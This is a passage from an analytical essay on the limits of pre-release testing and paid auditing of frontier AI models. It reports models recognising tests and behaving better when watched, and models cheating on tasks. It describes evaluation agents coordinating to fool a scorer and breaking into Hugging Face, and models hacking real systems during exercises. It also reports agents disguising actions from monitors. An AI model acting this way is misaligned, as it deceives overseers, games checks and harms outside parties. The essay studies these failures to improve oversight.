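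These gains may overstate what some users could achieve. The researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave it credit if any was right. A hacker can usually benefit from that many attempts, because it is clear whether an attack on a computer has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which answer is right. AISI likewise finds that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, so weak effort in testing probably distorts hacking tests more than biological ones.

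Besides using more computation, testers can bring out more of a model's ability by writing better instructions, supplying better tools or training it further on examples of the task. How they score the results can matter as much as the effort they put in. METR estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated on some attempts, and the estimate was about 11 hours if those counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based that on the general trend and on other scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

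A model that recognises a test may also hold back on purpose. A tester who would rather not find anything can get a low score by stopping early, and a reader of the report may have no way to tell.

### Safeguards that nobody broke in time

The engineer in the earlier example found the nerve-agent wording on the ninth day. A firm with a one-week contract would have found nothing and would have honestly reported that the safeguards held. A passed test shows that a few people did not break the safeguards in the time they had. After release, the model's attackers will outnumber the testers and have no deadline. Once one of them succeeds, others can copy the method.

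A better way to report safeguard tests is to show how the result changes with the number of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model counts as safe at n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Gray Swan, a commercial testing firm, used a similar approach for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks collected in earlier contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate against GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

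OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection were more reassuring, with Astra resisting 99.79% of the time, averaged over individual queries. The two results come from different attacks and measure different risks, so they don't contradict each other. At OpenAI's rate, a user who runs into one attack has a 0.21% chance of harm, but an attacker who can make 330 independent attempts has an even chance of getting through at least once.

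Sets of known attacks also go out of date. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, by having other AI models attack earlier GPT models. A newer model is likely to do well against attacks that worked on its predecessors, especially if its developer trained it on similar ones. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training, but people will still come up with attacks that neither attacking model would have tried. These tests left out the filters that protect the finished product, so the product should be harder to break than the model alone.

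Brundage and colleagues note that attackers can also hide their intent by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this, and it later turned up in real use. A test that judges one conversation at a time would miss it, however many conversations the testers tried.

Repairs raise the same problem. If the developer blocks the nerve-agent wording and the firm confirms that it no longer works, the firm has shown only that this one wording fails. No test of this kind can show that the safeguards are secure. A useful report would include how many skilled people attacked the model, how many hours they spent, what tools they used, and how long they took to first break the safeguards.

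### What the developer lets the tester see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also let them use a helpful-only version or switch off the filters.

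Grey-box access also lets a tester see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and train it further on the tester's own data. The probabilities help with the sampling problem. With them, a tester can find the probability of a particular harmful answer in a single calculation, as Jones and colleagues did for most of their forecasting. A tester who sees only the answers has to ask the same question many times to estimate that probability. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

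White-box access lets testers inspect everything in a model, including its internal signals as it works. They can then look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Testers without this access have to guess the trigger, and Charnock and colleagues report that such black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

Testers can learn things from company records that they could not learn from the model itself, however much access they had. If they know what went into the training data, they can guess which abilities to look for. The developer's full internal results would show whether it published only the favourable ones. Records of past incidents also help. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Outside testers might never have found these cases in a few weeks of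 testing.

Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving testers access. Information can leak, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site. That seems right for a handful of trusted testers, but the risks will be harder to manage if the law creates dozens of them.

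In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and that very few had seen a model's written reasoning. Some access has improved since then, and by June METR had both the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without its safeguards. Developers have also made testing harder by setting very low limits on requests and updating a model halfway through an evaluation. Some have switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy, which means that testers who don't notice will report on the wrong model.

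### How long testers get

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Outside testers have usually had much less time. Most of the figures below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries. The last row comes from METR.

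| Model | Released | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
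| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The list leaves out the many models for which nobody published a testing period, so the periods on it may not be typical. Testers sometimes get no time at all. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

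Charnock and colleagues write that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. That was more informative than a hurried pass would have been. But if testers are given a longer period, such as 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much in that time that their results no longer describe the version it releases.

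### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels give the auditor more time and deeper access, and for each level they specify what the auditor could still have missed.

At the first level, limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system, mostly through an API, and sees some internal information. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps in the company's paperwork. It would miss abilities that only more sophisticated testing would reveal, and anything the company chose to hide. In a fair conclusion, the auditor states how long it looked, what access it had, and that it found no evidence of a particular danger. Only the best current evaluations reach this level.

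The second level, moderate assurance, takes months and rests mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers itself. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff across departments, reads the records of release decisions and checks that the model it examined is the one on sale. This kind of audit should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but could still miss a secret training run or a determined fraud. In January 2026 the paper predicted that this level would become achievable by the middle of the year, with enough investment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* may be the closest example so far, but it covered four companies in an assessment window of only a month.

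High assurance, the lower of the two levels that are not yet feasible, would require several years of continuous oversight, with white-box access to every model and the authority to investigate anything. Very high assurance is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company is cheating, as one country might assume about another under an arms treaty. Auditors would need tamper-evident records of the company's computing and the right to inspect without notice. The paper's tentative dates for these levels becoming feasible were early and late 2027, provided serious investment began soon.

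An audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford either. Time is the greater obstacle. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 within ten weeks of releasing it, and a months-long audit that began when such a model launched could finish after its successor went on sale. The second level therefore makes more sense as a continuing check on a company than as a test each new model must pass before release.

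## Do test results hold when the model recognises the test or changes afterwards?

Even a long and well-equipped test helps a release decision only if the model behaves the same way in use. It may behave differently if it recognises the test, or if its developer or users change it after release. A model can also do harm before anyone decides to release it.

### Suspecting a test

Testers build honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could misbehave apparently unobserved, to see whether it does. A typical one is a programming task that the model can't finish honestly but could easily fake. If the model recognises the test, its honesty there is only weak evidence that it will be honest in real use.

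Models' ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has grown with each generation. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at noticing tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. By December 2026, in the testing behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

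Testers can look for such thoughts in the model's written reasoning, but they don't always appear there. In June, Anthropic described the evaluation awareness of Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore also examined the model's internal signals. An investigator with tools for interpreting those signals reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

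The 96% and 43% figures don't conflict, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Neither figure shows how the model would have behaved without the suspicion, which is cheema's main complaint. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how much less to trust the results.

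In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly. The blogger took a honeypot on which Anthropic's models cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its scoring. The experiment took a couple of days and tested the added line on only one honeypot, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, some of Fable 5.2's apparent gain in honesty over Fable 5.1 comes from recognising honeypots better.

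If a model cheats less when it suspects a test, the test can greatly understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats 30% of the time when it takes a task to be real and 5% of the time when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. The tester will measure a cheating rate of 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30%, or 6%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be close to 30%. The tester could look only at the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but 1,000 runs would contain just 40 of them. Even if the model cheated in none of those 40, the tester could rule out only rates above about 7%, and these runs may be unusual in other ways too.

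A model that suspected it was being tested as often in real use as in tests would behave much the same in both, so its test results would carry over fairly well. A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore alarming mainly if the rate in real use is much lower, but testers seldom see the rate in real use. Because this difference matters, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models could tell evaluation from deployment, as well as whether they would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI lab.

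### Behaviour and ability

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. Success at a task proves the ability, whether or not the model recognised the test. A model might fail on purpose, but to hide an ability it would have to underperform consistently across many tasks, and further training may bring the ability out anyway. Good behaviour is easier to fake because the model only has to act as expected when it detects a possible test.

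Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. But the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it had no time to develop.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer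 to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested one possible defence of the model, that it thought the developer was part of the exercise, by rebuilding the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

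Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that suspects a test may also mistake real work for a simulation and misbehave there. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

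The institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these situations, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. Someone reading a summary in a system card is unlikely to be able to tell, since two well-informed organisations with direct access to the models can't agree.

### More realistic tests and a look inside

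Evaluators mainly respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real work. The AI Security Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments, on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment testing. Honeypot tests tend to offer one suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, without the old files, half-finished conversations and dull tasks found in real work. Convincing imitations still seem hard to build, judging by the 96% result, and better models will presumably notice smaller mistakes.

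Testers with access to a model's internals can also identify the internal signals associated with recognising a test, weaken them and run the same scenario again. If the model then misbehaves more often, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. This would supply the estimate that Cheema asks for, although weakening a signal may also disturb other behaviour. Few outside testers get the white-box access this method requires.

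UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for the report presented in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence at all. This matters for a law that makes a model's release depend on a test. A regulator can set a pass mark for hacking ability with some confidence that the score is meaningful, but a pass mark for honesty might mostly reward models that are good at spotting honeypots.

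### Harm before release

Developers start using a new model long before they sell it, and they never sell some models. They let models write code, run experiments and work inside company networks. Much of this has already happened by the time a model is tested at release.

The most serious known case took place during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Around 1,200 of them left messages for one another through shared OpenAI infrastructure, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff wrote with a researcher from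 Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the answers they were supposed to capture, but believed that an automated scorer would also read their records and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended method. Hundreds of them then worked together to find a general way to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to evade.

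These agents recognised that they were being evaluated, which made them more dangerous because they were pursuing a high score and treated the outside world as a source of clues about it. Some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and refused to join the group, while others raised the same objection but then joined.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the company did not discover the attack until 19 and 20 July, through a security alert about its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay of about a week among the main findings. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early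 July did not realise what those signs meant.

METR's investigation was unusually detailed for outside work, but it had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, with about $400,000 worth of free model use. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The events in May and June and OpenAI's handling of the attack were outside their remit. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The broad account is well supported, since OpenAI's report agrees on the main points, but the exact counts are estimates.

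A test before release would not have prevented the attack, because the model that drove it was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards that protect its products, as testers normally do. When it later ran the benchmark with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The same model can therefore be fairly safe as a product but dangerous in the laboratory, and an outside evaluator who tested only the product would not have seen the more dangerous behaviour.

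Outside testers can also cause such harm. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic gave disclosures of this kind as its reason for raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment when it released Mythos 5.1. A law that sends every frontier model, with its safeguards off, to several outside firms will create more places where this can go wrong, so it should also set rules for how those firms isolate and monitor the models.

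The risk of catastrophe from a model's own misbehaviour may be greater before release than after it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophic harm of this kind unlikely to come from outside use, compared with the company's own use. Inside the company, a model can reach training systems, security tools and the next model, which ordinary customers can't reach. Anthropic now reviews a model before deploying it internally. An outside check for this risk would have to happen at the same point, but the European test is due only before a model goes on the market, and the Chinese rules leave out purely internal models. A release check is better suited to misuse, because most would-be attackers get access only when the model is on sale.

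### A different model by the time people use it

Developers keep working on a model after testers have examined one version of it. When Mythos 5.2 went on sale, METR's observations of an early snapshot were more than six weeks old. By then, METR was already referring readers to a newer assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

A small version change can alter a model's test results. In spring 2026, a month after Mythos Preview first launched, the AI Security Institute tested a newer snapshot of the model. The newer snapshot completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone relying on the earlier snapshot's results would have thought the model still couldn't complete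 the second network.

AI models across the field also change quickly. The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the later rate, ability grows almost sixfold in a year. An auditor who visits a company once a year, as the Illinois law requires, will find models very different from those in the last report.

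A model can also gain abilities without any change to the model itself. A chatbot that can describe an attack becomes more dangerous once its developer connects it to a web browser and a program that runs code. Customers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it on their own examples. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least watch for this, restore an older version or withdraw access.

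None of that is possible with open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone can download them. Users can then remove the safeguards through further training and run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can stop distributing the model but can't recall the copies. A useful test therefore has to measure what the model can do after testers have tried hard to remove its safeguards and add new skills. A finding that the original version refuses to discuss nerve agents is almost useless. The case for making a test a condition of release is strongest for open weights, because no one can correct a mistake after release.

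### Expiry dates and retesting

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an important assumption stops being true. In the nerve-agent case, the firm might write that its result applies to a named version of the model, with a particular filter and no access to laboratory software. If the developer replaced the filter, it could no longer advertise the old result.

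An expiry date alone would be too crude, since some findings go out of date much faster than others. A company may keep the same chain of command for safety decisions for a year but change its filters every week. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine three kinds of check. Auditors would periodically carry out in-depth examinations of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a review. Automated tools would continuously monitor things that change fast, such as how the model responds to requests and how the company has configured it.

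It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a new test. Developers adjust their systems constantly, and a full retest after every adjustment would overwhelm the few organisations able to do one. A looser rule would let a developer present a large improvement as a minor update. One workable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of automated tests after each update, and bring in human testers when the scores move by more than an agreed amount or the model gets a new kind of tool. That amount needs to be agreed in writing beforehand, because a developer in the middle of a launch will be inclined to see any change as small.

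Continuous monitoring can also catch failures that no test anticipated. OpenAI uses AI systems to read its agents' written reasoning and flag problems, but it had not used them on the evaluations that the attack on Hugging Face came from. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate already knowing what such an attack looks like. The company now requires this monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

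This kind of monitoring works only while models put their plans into readable words. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor over time. GPT-6 Astra already writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make models monitorable and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The records can also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

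Even when records are honest, there are too many for people to read. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the ones in its partner's tests, and that search found three. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts.

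## How can payment by the tested company change the verdict?

All these limits apply even to a tester with nothing to gain from the result. Under the Illinois law and most American proposals, the developer chooses the tester and pays its fee, which gives the tester a stake in the result. This arrangement can turn a failing verdict into a published pass in four ways, only one of which requires the tester to knowingly go easy on a client.

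### Picking the best of several opinions

Opinion shopping means asking several testers to assess a model and using the most favourable result. Suppose a model doesn't meet the safety standard, and each of five honest testers has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The developer can then publish that pass and withhold the other results. Readers will see an honest report from a competent tester, but they won't know that other testers failed the model.

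In practice, testers' mistakes won't be fully independent. Testers who rely on the same public benchmarks will tend to miss the same things, so a fifth opinion may add little. Shopping among testers helps a developer most when honest testers disagree a lot, as Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue about credit ratings. They assume that every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the issuer, the company selling the asset, can shop among the forecasts. The issuer gains little if the asset is simple, because the forecasts nearly agree. As assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more and the highest one becomes more misleading.

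If five scores follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will be nearly 12 points too high. Measurements of frontier models can vary far more than that. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely.

More competition among testers could make the problem worse. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) compares a market with one rating agency to a market with two. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good one, and under a broad range of assumptions the market works less well with two agencies. This result depends on some investors taking ratings at face value. More sophisticated investors treat a missing rating as bad news. Readers of AI system cards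 can rarely do the same, because a developer may have an innocent reason for not publishing an outside test, such as the tester not having time.

A developer can also shop for a lenient tester before testing begins. It could ask three firms how they would treat a borderline safeguard and hire the one whose answer it likes best. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't prevent this, since the fee would be the same whatever the verdict.

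### Weighing one client against a reputation

A tester may also be lenient because it fears losing the client. Let G be the income it keeps by being lenient, p the chance that someone later exposes the leniency, and L the income it would then lose. If the tester cares only about money, it will be lenient when

G > p × L.

In a model by Bolton and colleagues, rating agencies inflate a rating when the fee exceeds the loss they expect from damage to their reputation. After a default, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its reports from then on, but they forgive an honest mistake.

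Suppose a testing firm has ten clients, each worth $6 million in future income. It would lose one client if it issued a failing verdict, so G is $6 million, and all ten if its leniency were exposed, so L is $60 million. If the chance of exposure, p, is 12%, the expected loss from leniency is $7.2 million, and the firm does better by being honest. With only four clients, L falls to $24 million and the expected loss to about $2.9 million, so the firm does better by being lenient. More generally, a firm with N equally valuable clients gains from leniency whenever p is below 1/N.

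Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the firm has ten clients again, but failures take five years to surface. If the firm discounts future income by 10% a year, the expected loss of $7.2 million is worth about $4.5 million today, which is less than the $6 million it would keep by being lenient.

Very few companies train frontier models. Six signed the White House Accord, and a testing firm that served only those six, in equal shares, would gain from leniency unless the chance of exposure was above about 17%. The chance may be far lower for rare catastrophes, so even an enormous harm may do little to deter the tester from leniency. If a flaw that the tester overlooked has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that investigators could trace to the flaw, and nothing else would reveal the leniency, the firm would need more than 100 equal clients for honesty to be more profitable.

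A testing firm with plenty of other business has more to lose from a damaged reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a formal model in which reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency will be lax some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it will inflate every rating to profit from the trust it has built up. By this argument, a big audit firm with thousands of ordinary clients should be harder to sway than a specialist in frontier AI.

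But the person who signs the report may have different incentives from the firm. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that an audit partner's career can depend heavily on a few accounts, even if the firm could easily lose any one of them. A partner with a single client has no other clients to lose, so leniency is in the partner's interest unless exposure is certain.

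Auditors have reason to fear losing a client, since companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also bid low for an audit and hope to recover the money through later work, which makes keeping the client more valuable. Still, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Research on whether large consulting fees bias auditors is also disputed.

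The balance between earning fees and protecting a reputation can change over time. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say the value of a rating agency's reputation depends on fee income, the likelihood of defaults, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when more investors trust ratings and failures are less likely to expose an agency. They also expect agencies to favour large and repeat clients, and a developer that releases a major model every few months would be both.

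### Bias in people who mean to be fair

A tester can also be lenient without realising it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argue that the main problem in auditing is unconscious bias rather than fraud. Accounting often requires subjective judgement, and auditors work closely with their clients, so even honest and careful auditors can distort the numbers without meaning to.

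Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them, using 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

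No real client or fee was at stake, and the auditors had reason to be wary of bias because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. But the gap was only eight percentage points. The auditors' own valuations also favoured whoever had supposedly hired them, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

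In a second experiment, paid volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

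Some advisers received a flat fee and gained nothing by favouring their side, yet their private estimates were biased too. The researchers found no significant difference between them and advisers whose pay depended on the sale price, though with only 56 advisers the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. If the finding holds for professional testers, the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result would leave much of this bias in place.

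Forensic experts show a similar bias. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some experts showed no bias. The researchers later sent the participants their scores, but this did little to convince them that they were biased. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that public-sector experts suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

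In their account of the experiment in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note that the bias was stronger on the scoring method that left more to the expert's judgement. AI tests also differ in how much judgement they require. A tester can easily check whether a model took over a simulated network, but whether a partly correct recipe for a biological weapon would "meaningfully help" a beginner is largely a matter of opinion. Biased testers would therefore probably distort findings about biological weapons more than findings about hacking.

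Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed the credibility of a statement in a child abuse case. The side that had supposedly hired them did not significantly change their overall ratings, but it did affect which evidence they stressed. Half the participants used a structured method for weighing competing explanations, which didn't measurably reduce the bias. So the hiring side does not always change an expert's conclusion, but a structured method may not prevent the bias when it does.

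Small favours may also grow over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that an auditor might first accept a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. If the client goes slightly further the next year, the auditor cannot object without admitting an earlier mistake. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they have done. This is a hypothesis, but it is easy to imagine in AI testing. A testing firm that called a nerve-agent recipe an "edge case" when it worked one time in five would find it awkward to fail the next model for a recipe that worked one time in four.

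### Deciding what the tester looks at

A developer can also get a favourable report without any misjudgement by the tester. As the client, it can negotiate which version of the model the contract covers, how long the work lasts, which dangers are in scope and what the tester may publish. It could commission a test of only the version with filters. It could pay for a small token budget, knowing that the model might do far better with a larger one. The report could then be accurate but leave out the main danger.

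If the scope of a financial audit was materially limited, the auditor can issue a "qualified" opinion that identifies the limitation. AI testing has no settled equivalent, so readers have to work out for themselves which tests are missing.

Control over publication matters just as much. In the ratings market that Bolton and colleagues describe, an issuer pays only if it wants the rating made public, so investors may never see an unwelcome one. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are much more optimistic about reputation, but they also find that investors get distorted information because buyers of ratings need not reveal them. An AI developer's right to withhold confidential information can have a similar effect, even if its purpose is legitimate.

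Testers often let the client comment on a draft, which helps them correct mistakes but also gives the client a chance to reframe the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, examined this with AI models playing both the auditor and the audited party in 150 borderline cases, where the evidence fell just short of what the policy required. In about one case in eight, the auditor objected at first but passed the case, sometimes with caveats, after a reply that contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%.

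When the audited party had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly passed none of 25 cases. The sample is small, so this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 11%. The models also had no fees to protect, so the experiment is at most an analogy for what happens between people. It does suggest that it would be useful to publish the tester's original finding alongside the revised one and explain what new evidence justified the change.

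### What leniency does to a certificate

A calculation shows how much a lenient tester can weaken a certificate. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true figures for frontier models. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of the 100 unsafe ones pass, as do 855 of the 900 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 2.3% chance (20 out of 875) of being unsafe.

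If the tester waives half of the failures it finds, without knowing which are mistakes, an average of 40 more unsafe models and 22.5 more safe ones pass, and the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises to 6.4%. The last row of the table is for a developer that can try five strict testers and needs only one pass, assuming that the testers' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models that pass, out of 100 | Safe models that pass, out of 900 | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
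|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One strict tester | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
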